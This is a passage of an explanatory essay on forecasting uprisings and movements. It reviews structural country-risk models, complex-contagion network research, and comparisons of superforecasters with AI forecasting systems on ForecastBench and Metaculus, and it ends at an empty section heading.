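Most of the Task Force's events were wars, coups or mixtures of the two. Chenoweth and Ulfelder asked whether similar methods would work for major nonviolent uprisings, and compared four theories of why these happen. In grievance theories, people rise up because of hardship and injustice. In modernisation theory, the causes are changes such as urbanisation and education, which can create demands that an old regime doesn't meet. In resource mobilisation theory, the organisations, money and communications that protesters need matter most. In political opportunity theory, people rise up when they see an opening, such as a contested election or a split in the government.

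Political opportunity predicted uprisings best, both on the data used to build the models and on other cases. Grievances and resources helped a little. The mixed forecasts for 2011 and 2012 came from a model that combined the most useful variables from all four theories. Chenoweth and Ulfelder took those forecasts as a reason to focus less on structure and more on agency, meaning what organisers and participants choose to do.

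That conclusion may be premature, because a poor forecast could also mean that the researchers had the wrong variables or too simple a statistical method. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, tested the second possibility. They compared eight algorithms and five ways of averaging them, training them on data from 1995 to 2008 and then predicting later years. The data included slow-moving conditions, such as population and human rights, and yearly counts of political events that software had extracted from news reports.

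The best models reached an AUC of 0.829 for unarmed campaigns, compared with about 0.75 for Chenoweth and Ulfelder's best. For armed conflict, they reached 0.978. Algorithms that combine many decision trees did much better than ordinary logistic regression, but every method predicted unarmed campaigns less accurately than armed conflict.

The near-perfect 0.978 is for an easier problem than the Task Force's. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari predicted whether a country would have a campaign in a given year, including one that was already under way. Wars tend to continue, so a war this year is a very good predictor of war next year. The researchers did not give these models the previous year's conflict directly, but they acknowledge that the event counts may sometimes reveal it. They also say that models which do use it often predict new conflicts poorly.

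The model had mixed results on the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa, which had come as a surprise. It gave Morocco a 97.5% chance of an unarmed campaign and Egypt 50.7%, but Tunisia only 0.3%, Bahrain 0.2%, Jordan 0.1% and Syria 0%. All six countries had one. The model made no forecast for Libya or Yemen because data were missing.

The probabilities for the 17 countries with forecasts add up to about 1.6 expected unarmed campaigns. There were seven, so the model badly underestimated the total. It still ranked the countries quite well. Tunisia, Bahrain and Jordan had tiny probabilities, but they ranked above almost all the countries that had no unarmed campaign. Counting ties as half, the AUC for these 17 countries is about 0.85.

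Both sides of the debate can therefore find support in the same forecasts. Social structure seems to have helped indicate which Arab countries were more likely to rise up, but nobody would have prepared for a revolution in Tunisia based on a forecast of 0.3%. The total may have been so far off partly because the uprisings were not independent. Success in Tunisia encouraged people elsewhere, and the model had no measure of protest in neighbouring countries. Even with one, a yearly forecast based on 2010 data would have missed most of what Egyptians learned from Tunisia in January 2011.

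Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari don't expect this problem to disappear. They distinguish between slow structural conditions, political events that raise tension over months, and the incident that sets off a crisis, such as the self-immolation of Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor. They think better data will help predict the build-up of tension, but that the incidents will probably remain impossible to predict.

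### Models that stop working

A structural model also works only if old patterns still hold. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, re-tested the Task Force model on different periods and found that its accuracy varied substantially. It was highest in 1995 to 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively poor in more recent years.

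Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline, even though the uprisings took place in autocracies, which the model treats as fairly safe. They found similar problems with Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model and with a model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The original model may also have looked more accurate than it was because the test decade overlapped with the data used to choose the variables. Both explanations could be true, and either one means that the 80% figure is too optimistic for a forecast made today.

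The original model also can no longer produce new forecasts, because nobody has updated the data on state-led discrimination since 2009, according to *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021). Baillie and colleagues built a replacement from data that are still available. They added one variable at a time and stopped when another brought no significant improvement. The resulting model uses only regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode.

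They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUC. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of events that the model catches. The area is roughly the average precision as the threshold for a warning falls and recall rises. Random guessing scores about the same as the base rate, which was 2% in their data.

The one-year model scored 0.108 on the years 1975 to 1999 and 0.078 on 2000 to 2015, which Baillie and colleagues had set aside for testing. The later score is still about four times better than guessing, but even a good warning system of this kind is wrong most of the time. They say the drop is not a sign of overfitting (fitting a model to accidents in the old data), because 0.078 is within the range they had expected, 0.04 to 0.18. But that range is so wide that the score could have fallen by more than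 half and stayed within it.

More complicated methods did not help here. A technique that chose its own variables picked 11 on average, different ones each time, and scored only 0.038 on the later years. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari did get gains from complex algorithms, but they had detailed event counts and were predicting conflicts that were far more common. With only 109 onsets in four decades, a flexible method can easily fit patterns that aren't real. Adding older data may not help either, since Baillie and colleagues found no clear benefit from training their model on more than about 17 years of history.

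Chenoweth (2026) has since extended the worry to her own research. In *Thinking (about peace science) in time*, a presidential address to other peace researchers, she described three lines of work in which her findings were valid when she published them but may have applied only to a particular period. She recommended that researchers routinely extend old studies with new data. Forecasters therefore have reason to distrust any accuracy figure that is more than a few years old.

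### What a ranking is worth

People who build these models usually accept that most warnings will be false alarms, but they say a ranking can still help a government or an aid agency decide where to look. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a report from the think tank fp21, goes further and says that forecasting methods have improved so much that "it would be irresponsible to ignore them", as long as users keep testing them.

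In the Task Force's test on 1995 to 2004, only about 7% of the warnings were right, but flagged countries had about 24 times the risk of the rest. Unflagged countries had an onset in 0.3% of country-years. Suppose an agency can spend $1 million on preparations that are useful only if a crisis comes. The spending is worthwhile if it would save more than about $14 million in a crisis in a flagged country, or more than about $330 million in an unflagged one. This calculation leaves out the harm the preparations might do if the forecast were wrong, which is small for emergency stocks but large for supporting a crackdown.

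The defenders' case has two weak points. The ratio of 24 comes from the decade in which the model performed best, and the advantage is probably smaller now. A ranking is also useful only if it improves on existing judgments, and most diplomats in the 1990s already knew that Haiti was less stable than Sweden. The published tests mostly compare models with each other, so they don't show how often a model would have changed an expert's mind. The case is weaker still for unarmed uprisings, because the model also gave very low probabilities to most of the countries that surprised experts in 2011.

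Baillie and colleagues' two-year model is an example of structural forecasting at its best. In 2002, it put the Central African Republic's risk of instability at 30%, with a margin of error from 20% to 43%, when the average was about 5%. The estimate was high mainly because the country was a factional democracy. For a full democracy with the same infant mortality and history, it would have been 3%, although this comparison doesn't prove that reform would have prevented a crisis. For Ivory Coast in 2000, the model gave 10%, mostly because of high infant mortality. Civil war broke out in Ivory Coast in September 2002, and the Central African government fell in March 2003. Both forecasts were high enough to justify extra attention, but they still made two more years of stability the more likely outcome in each country.

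## Does early spread show which movements will grow?

Structural models can rate a country before a movement starts. Once one exists, a forecaster can also look at who has joined and whom they know. Suppose two new sects each have 300 members, but one is in a single town and the other has ten members in each of thirty towns. Neither a headcount nor a model based on regime type and infant mortality would distinguish them. Researchers who study social networks think the difference matters a great deal and is visible early enough to be useful for forecasting.

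One advantage of this approach is that it avoids Kuran's problem, because a forecaster who can watch people join doesn't have to find out what everyone secretly thinks. But it can't predict as far ahead, since there is nothing to watch until the movement has begun.

### Why beliefs spread differently from diseases

A virus or a piece of gossip is a simple contagion, because one contact is enough to pass it on. In a complex contagion, people need encouragement from several others before they adopt something. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) gives the example of HIV, which spread rapidly through networks of casual ties, while measures to prevent it failed to spread through the same networks.

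Anything costly, difficult or unfamiliar is likely to be a complex contagion, which people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Some things become more useful as more people have them, as fax machines did. Some claims are easier to believe when they come from several independent sources. People also want to know that what they're doing is acceptable. For example, doctors held back from approved new treatments until they had seen several colleagues use them. All of this applies to joining a banned party or a new church. If one friend invites you to a secret meeting, he might be reckless or an informer, and it doesn't help much if he asks five times. You would find it more convincing if four friends had each been and come home safely.

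A "long tie" connects two people who have few or no contacts in common. Long ties help a disease spread because they take it to places it hasn't reached. A risky belief can travel along the same tie but spread no further, because the person at the far end has heard it from only one source.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people are numbered around a circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side. A simple contagion that starts with persons 1 and 2 moves two places in each direction at every step, so it reaches everyone in 250 steps. If person 1 also knows person 500, a second outbreak starts on the far side and the time falls to about 125 steps.

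Now suppose everyone needs two supporters among their contacts before joining. Person 3 knows both 1 and 2, so she joins. Person 4 knows 2 but not 1, so has to wait for 3 to join. The belief moves one place in each direction per step and takes 499 steps. The long tie from 1 to 500 makes no difference, because person 500 knows only one supporter. With a second tie, from 2 to 500, person 500 joins, but his neighbours still know only one supporter. A third tie, from 3 to 501, gives person 501 a second supporter, and the belief then spreads along the far side without any more long ties. Network researchers call a set of overlapping ties like this a wide bridge.

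Long ties can even hinder the spread of a belief if they replace local ones. If person 10 drops person 12 for a friend far away, person 12 will know only one supporter, person 11, when the belief arrives, and the spread will stop there. The belief can still reach person 12 from the other direction around the circle, but a second break on the other side would keep it from reaching anyone between the two breaks.

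### Two experiments on networks

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the idea on 1,528 people from health websites. Centola gave each person an anonymous profile and a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. In half of the networks, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies. In the other half, he rewired the ties at random, which removed most of this clustering without changing how many buddies each person had. Each trial began with one member, whose buddies received a message encouraging them to register for a health forum. Whenever somebody registered, that person's buddies got a message too.

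After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. The behaviour also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after two messages than after one. A third message raised the likelihood a little more, and further messages had no significant effect. People with more buddies in the forum also used it more. According to MIT News, 15% of those with one buddy there came back, compared with more than 30% of those with two and more than 40% of those with three.

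This is strong causal evidence, because Centola assigned people to their places at random. But it doesn't fit the strict model of the ring. Each of the twelve networks started with a single member sending messages, so if everyone had needed two messages, nobody would have registered. Many people evidently needed only one, which matters for an argument about long ties below.

Joining a religious or ideological movement also differs from registering on a free website. Registering takes a few minutes and carries no risk of prison, and nobody in the experiment argued against it, whereas relatives, priests and police may all argue against a new faith. In theory, people need more encouragement to take a riskier step, so clustering might matter even more for movements than it did for the forum, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

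The second experiment tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

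In five groups, the confederates made up no more than 21% of the members, and all five attempts to introduce a new name failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using it. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name each time. In one of the five pairs of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

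Centola and colleagues don't expect the tipping point to be a quarter everywhere, so counting activists may not be enough to forecast whether a movement will grow. In their model, the required minority is larger when people remember more past encounters. Other estimates of the critical mass run from 3.5% to 40%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). In the model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), a very small minority could be enough when people met in groups and were reluctant to change their views.

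The size of the minority needed also depends on what it promotes. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of language models played a similar naming game, and a larger minority was needed to overturn a name that the models already tended to favour. With one model, the whole population abandoned the less favoured name without any committed minority.

The naming game leaves out most of what makes a creed hard to change. Players have no reason to care which name wins, as long as they match, whereas Catholics in 1520 and the authorities cared a great deal about which creed won. Players also meet everyone in the group at random, so the minority can't first build up strength in one part of it, as movements usually do. Even if the figure were right, a movement with the unshakeable support of a quarter of the population is no longer at an early stage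 and is easy to notice without a theory.

### Recruitment in Spain

On 15 May 2011, tens of thousands of people in 59 Spanish cities demonstrated over the political response to the financial crisis, and hundreds then camped in city squares. Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011), in *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, tracked 87,569 Twitter users for a month around that date. They calculated what share of the accounts each user followed were already tweeting about the protests when that user first did.

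These shares were spread fairly evenly between none and all, with small peaks at zero and one half. Most users joined after a sudden burst of activity among their contacts, although the earliest joined without one. The early participants were scattered across the network, while the people who set off the longest chains of messages tended to be near its centre. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues took the results as evidence of social influence and complex contagion.

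The even spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If users didn't influence each other and each started tweeting at a random time, someone who started after 30% of users would typically find about 30% of their contacts already active, and someone in the middle would find about half. The shares would still be spread evenly from none to all.

The bursts are better evidence, but a dramatic evening in Madrid could also make many connected people tweet at once. The researchers checked for one shared cause, the news media, which had barely covered the movement before 15 May. When coverage began, people did not become more likely to join without active contacts. News coverage is therefore a less likely explanation, but the events themselves remain a possible one.

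The data also include few people who stayed out, because the researchers built the network from people who had posted about the protests. By the end, only about 2% of the users had remained silent. The researchers did not study protests that failed to grow, and they say their work doesn't help predict when a mobilisation like this one will happen again.

A movement can seem to spread from person to person when people are reacting to the same event. Max Weber gave the example of people on a street who put up their umbrellas at the same time when a shower begins, because of the rain and not because of each other. *Mesolevel Networks and the Diffusion of Social Movements* (Hedström, Sandell and Stern, 2000) adds that if the rain moved along the street, the umbrellas would seem to spread by imitation. Friends also tend to be alike in age, income and politics, so the same news or hardship can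 prompt them to act at about the same time. *Multi-Stage Complex Contagions* (Melnik, Ward and colleagues, 2011) argues that large datasets offer little hope of separating influence from similarity unless researchers combine the data with a model of how people influence each other.

A forecaster can sometimes predict spread without knowing its cause. If umbrellas always open from left to right, someone at the right-hand end can predict which will open next. But that prediction will fail once the rain stops, and a forecaster who thinks people are imitating each other won't expect it to.

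### Breadth before size

*Predictive Analysis for Social Processes II* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2009) is the most direct attempt to forecast a movement's growth from its early spread. In its mathematical models, people interact often within a "social context", such as a workplace, family or neighbourhood, and only occasionally outside it. A movement could become large in these models only if it was infectious enough within a context and people moved between contexts often enough. Early activity in many different contexts predicted success considerably better than the total amount of activity.

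To measure breadth in practice, they divided blogs into communities that mostly linked to each other. They then calculated the entropy of the posts about an issue,

E = −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of the posts that appeared in community i. If 100 posts all appear in one community, E is 0. If they are split evenly among four, E is 1.39. If 97 are in one community and one is in each of the other three, E is only 0.17, so a few stray mentions elsewhere hardly raise it.

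In *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events*, Colbaugh and Glass (2012) applied this to fourteen events that might have set off large protests. Seven did, including a Danish newspaper's publication of cartoons of Muhammad in September 2005. The other seven included a 2006 lecture in which Pope Benedict XVI quoted controversial remarks about Islam. In the cartoon case, entropy rose sharply a few weeks before the number of posts did, and both rose before the violence. Entropy stayed low after the lecture.

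They trained a classifier on half of the fourteen events, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. It sorted all the events correctly, and its most useful input was the number of communities with early activity. Breadth across communities was also the best early clue in their larger test on phrases that spread online.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the fourteen cases were chosen fairly, a method that was right only 77% of the time would have about a one in forty chance of getting them all right. Half of these events led to protests, but few provocations do in general, so in everyday use most of the method's warnings could still be false alarms, as with the country models.

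A more serious problem is that Colbaugh and Glass used posts from different periods for the two groups. For events that led to protests, they used the eight weeks ending two weeks before the protests began, and for the others, the eight weeks immediately after the trigger. The French riots of 2005, which were in the first group, began within hours of the deaths of two teenagers, so the posts for that case would all date from before the deaths. The classifier may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of period apart. A forecaster also wouldn't know when to stop collecting posts, because the date of the protest would still be unknown.

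The idea still makes sense in theory, as long as each local group is large enough. In the opening example, ten believers in each of thirty towns can support one another and win over neighbours. If the same 300 people lived in 300 different towns, the spread would look even broader, but a belief that needs two supporters to spread could not get started, because no town would have two.

### Agitators and preachers

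Colbaugh and Glass's main historical example is the Swedish Social Democratic Party, which was founded in 1889 and was the largest party in Sweden by 1914. They report that early activity in several geographical areas was an important predictor of how the party spread, but they give no figures. The example is based on work by Hedström and colleagues, who studied the founding of local party organisations from 1894 to 1911.

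The party grew with the help of travelling agitators. The first was August Palm, a tailor, who gave a speech called "What Do Socialists Want?" in Malmö in 1881 and then toured the country. The party's yearbooks list 43 agitators. They also carried news of what workers elsewhere were doing, which linked remote districts that otherwise had little contact. Hedström and colleagues concluded from simulations and the founding records that the agitators' routes mattered considerably, although some labour historians had thought the agitators made only a marginal difference.

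This doesn't fit the strict version of complex contagion well, because an agitator's route is a chain of long ties. A gifted speaker may have more influence than one ordinary contact. Melnik and colleagues simulated something similar on a real Facebook network of University of Oklahoma students. People joined once 15% of their contacts had, and joining barely spread from a starting group of about 2%. When people with especially strong support among their contacts gained one and a half times the normal influence, the same starting group set off a cascade across the network. Another possible explanation is that an agitator spoke to a whole hall at once, so anyone tempted to join could see others who were too.

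The Swedish case is limited evidence about prediction because it covers only one party, which won. The agitators also chose where to go. They often visited districts with little party activity, which would make their influence look smaller than it was, but they also favoured places with many workers, who may have been ready to organise anyway.

Palm and his colleagues resembled the travelling revivalists of their time, and similar research exists on religion. In a 2012 study of the Reformation, the sociologists Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff found that towns whose students had gone to Wittenberg, where Martin Luther taught, were more likely to adopt the new faith. Students who came home together could form a wide bridge, unlike a lone pamphlet. But Weber's umbrella problem applies here too, because towns that were already sympathetic may have sent more students to Wittenberg.

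The evidence on early Christianity is thinner, because nobody has a record of who knew whom. Rodney Stark argued in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that the religion grew mainly through friends and relatives, but he relied heavily on sociologists' observations of modern converts. Both studies start with a movement known to have succeeded, and neither compares it with the many sects that had students or relatives in other towns and still disappeared.

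### What a network map leaves out

Even with a perfect map of who knows whom, a forecast would depend on how much encouragement people need, which varies between people and between causes. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) measured this by offering 399 people a series of gambles. Each gamble was a draw from an urn of 40 balls. A blue ball earned 300 points and an orange one earned nothing, while declining the gamble earned a guaranteed 100. Participants said whether they would accept if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had accepted.

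When 90% of the balls were visibly blue, people who were willing to accept at all needed an average of 0.3 peers to accept first. When half were blue, they needed 1.8. Hiding the colours of half the balls in the 90% blue urn raised its average to 1.6. The same people therefore behaved almost as in a simple contagion for one urn and as in a complex contagion for another. A movement's appeal and dangers can change overnight, for instance after a massacre or an amnesty, while the network stays the same.

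Lazzaro and colleagues point out that these thresholds are hidden outside the laboratory, because we see each person's decision at only one level of support. If a woman joins a protest after three friends have joined, she may have needed all three, or she may have needed one and been busy that week.

Later work has also weakened the claim that long ties hold back complex contagions. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) studied the ring with a threshold of two, but allowed people occasionally to join after only one contact had. If the chance of this is 1% per step, a break in the local ties delays the belief by about 100 steps instead of stopping it. As the number of supporters grows, two of them will eventually know the same distant person, and the belief spreads to another part of the ring. In simulations with 1,000 people, replacing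 half of the local ties with random long ones sped up the spread as long as the chance of joining after one contact was above 0.74%. In larger networks, an even smaller chance is enough.

Lazzaro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by putting their participants' measured thresholds into a simulated network. In the simulation, long ties never reduced the spread. They increased it most when thresholds were moderate, and made little difference when nearly everyone or nearly no one was willing to join.

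Centola's forum seems to contradict this. Many people registered after one message, so the noise was well above 1%, but adoption still spread better in the clustered networks. The most likely reason is that a person with one active contact in the ring model gets a new chance to join at every step until they do, while someone who ignores an email may never think about it again. The forum networks were also small, with at most 144 members, so long ties had few distant places to reach.

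The cause probably determines which of these is closer to a real movement. A neighbour who goes to a new church every Sunday can keep drawing people in, while a call to join tomorrow's march only works until the march is over. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a belief reached an average of 67% of the language models in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. But those agents never adopted the belief without reinforcement and almost always did with it, and clustering helps most under those conditions.

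Even the direction of spread is hard to read from a map of who knows whom. The three-tie bridge on the ring carried a belief from persons 1, 2 and 3 to persons 500 and 501, but it can't carry one back. If the belief starts at 500 and 501, persons 1 and 2 each know only person 500 on the far side, and person 3 knows only 501, so none of them has the two supporters they need. Changing one tie, so that 501 knows person 2 instead of person 3, would make the bridge work both ways.

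*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) showed with proofs and simulations that when people need several contacts before they join, most paths through a network work in only one direction. The imbalance grew as people needed more contacts, and it remained when some people could join with fewer than they usually needed. These "complex contagions" also tended to spread from the edge of the network towards its best-connected members.

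That last result conflicts with part of Colbaugh and Glass's method, which treats early activity among the best-connected blogs as a sign of success. Both could be right, because repeating a phrase online takes almost no effort and may spread much like a simple contagion, while joining a risky cause does not. A forecaster would have to decide which kind of contagion a new movement is to tell whether early support at the centre is a sign that it will grow.

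Tschofenig and Guilbeault think the way to deal with such unpredictability has been to observe the spread as it happens, because the first few members' contacts reveal little about what lies several steps beyond them. This favours tracking which communities a movement has reached over predicting its route. It also gives less warning, since the forecaster has to wait until the movement has crossed some of the bridges between communities.

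## How good are skilled forecasters, human and machine?

Thresholds, country rankings and maps of contacts each provide part of the evidence about a movement, but a forecaster still has to turn that evidence into a probability, such as a 15% chance that a certain prime minister loses office by December. Supporters of the fourth view think that some people are reliably good at this, that scoring people's forecasts shows who they are, and that AI systems can now do similar work for a dollar or two per question.

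### From experts to superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began tracking the accuracy of experts' forecasts in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed deeply about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). By 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same.

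In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the specialists were barely more accurate than random guessing. Events they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't happen. Simple rules, such as assuming that the current trend would continue, did better. For events about five years away, the specialists' accuracy fell towards chance.

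But experts who borrowed from many theories and doubted their own conclusions outperformed those who explained everything with one big idea. Someone who attributed every upheaval to hidden discontent, or to a surplus of ambitious graduates, would probably have been in the weaker group.

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Five research teams gave daily probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, most of them less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people who worked in groups were about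 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. The project also compared prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, with polls in which they gave probabilities and updated them as often as they liked. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the best polls were at least as accurate as the markets when the answers were combined using good methods.

By Tetlock's account, the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other four teams. The project's top 2% after the first year, 58 people out of about 2,800, became the first "superforecasters". About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, whereas nearly all of them would have dropped out if they had merely been lucky. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers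 were about events 100 days away.

The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high as a measure of individual skill, because the project teamed superforecasters with each other, giving them better colleagues. But luck can't explain the result, and the random assignment shows that training and teamwork help. The tournament provides much less evidence about forecasts of distant events. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner accept that nobody has shown any skill at predicting geopolitics ten years ahead, beyond obvious predictions.

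### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose someone asks whether the prime minister of a country with growing student protests will leave office by 31 December. A language model could answer from its training data alone, but that data ends at a fixed date. Specialised systems therefore combine the model with other steps. Cassi, the system that led the ForecastBench rankings in July 2026, works roughly as follows, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

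The system first breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether an election is due, whether the governing coalition is splitting and how often prime ministers survive protests of this size. It writes search queries for each, collects articles and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make separate forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

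Many systems add a recalibration step. If p is the original forecast, the new forecast q comes from

log(q / (1 − q)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

where the developers choose a and b to fit past questions. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. Applied to two tournaments' worth of bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, recalibration improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research. It could backfire for uprisings, because the same setting would turn a 5% chance of a revolution into 1.2%. That is fine if the models exaggerate the risk of revolutions as they do other unlikely events, but developers have few revolutions to check it on.

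The choice of model once mattered most. By the autumn of 2025, most competitors were using one of the best models, and the steps they added made about as much difference as nine months of progress in the models. Prize-winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with seven for the others. The top fifteen spent about $1.40 per question and were far more likely than weaker prize winners to calculate base rates explicitly.

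AI systems' main advantage over human forecasters is that they can read much more. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. A system forecasting protests in forty countries wouldn't have to skip most of the local news, as a person would.

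### Level with the best people

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks it gives the AI systems 500 new questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and a database of protests and political violence. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

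In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, Cassi, scored below the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as they are would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, which is stronger evidence of a real gap. Cassi was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

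The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Perfect forecasts score 100, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. In the autumn of 2026, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. He points out that even 68.9 is a long way from 100. A forecaster would get that score by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that then happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

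Metaculus runs a different test, FutureEval, in which ten of its best human forecasters, the "Pros", answer the same live questions as the bots. It combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column shows the bot probability each score would correspond to if the Pros had given the outcome 60%.

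| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). They still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten had in 2024, so selecting good bots mattered too.

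AI has improved at forecasting faster than superforecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). AI had drawn level, if not clearly ahead, within five months. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He thinks ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems.

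### An old human score and a visible price

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells its superforecasters' work, disputes the July result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human score on ForecastBench dates from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

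These are fair complaints, and the institute lists the old human score among its caveats and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids most of the problem because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring round, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that Pros led "by a large margin", but that lead had mostly disappeared by the spring. FutureEval doesn't show how people and bots compare over longer periods, when people can revise a forecast for months as a crisis develops.

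The second objection is that the bots may be copying market prices. For market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system could look skilful by repeating that price, when the skill belonged to the people betting. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who only copied the market price would score 70.93 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that these two can reasonably be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without the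 correction, both beat the price (p = 0.004 and 0.017).

So the objection holds for most bots, but probably not for the best one. The humans also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) likewise found that leading language models added almost nothing to the price, while superforecasters added far more. That fits with Dominus's result if the gain comes from the search and aggregation steps in a system like Cassi. But the evidence that superforecasters beat the market comes from only 57 resolved questions.

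AI forecasters' reliance on market prices is a bigger problem for movements than for interest rates. According to Good Judgment, an AI system that the Financial Times tested on US Federal Reserve decisions matched the market by relying on it. There is usually no market for forecasts about a young sect or a student protest in a provincial town. On market questions, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% to everything. Those models had no search tools, so a full system would do better than 51.5, but a score achieved with a market price may not hold without one.

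Claims from before 2026 that AI matches superforecasters deserve less trust. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, but its main test used questions that had already resolved, so its searches could return articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this leakage affected 1.65% of AIA's search results, and that AIA's live test had only 64 questions.

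### Does the skill carry over to movements?

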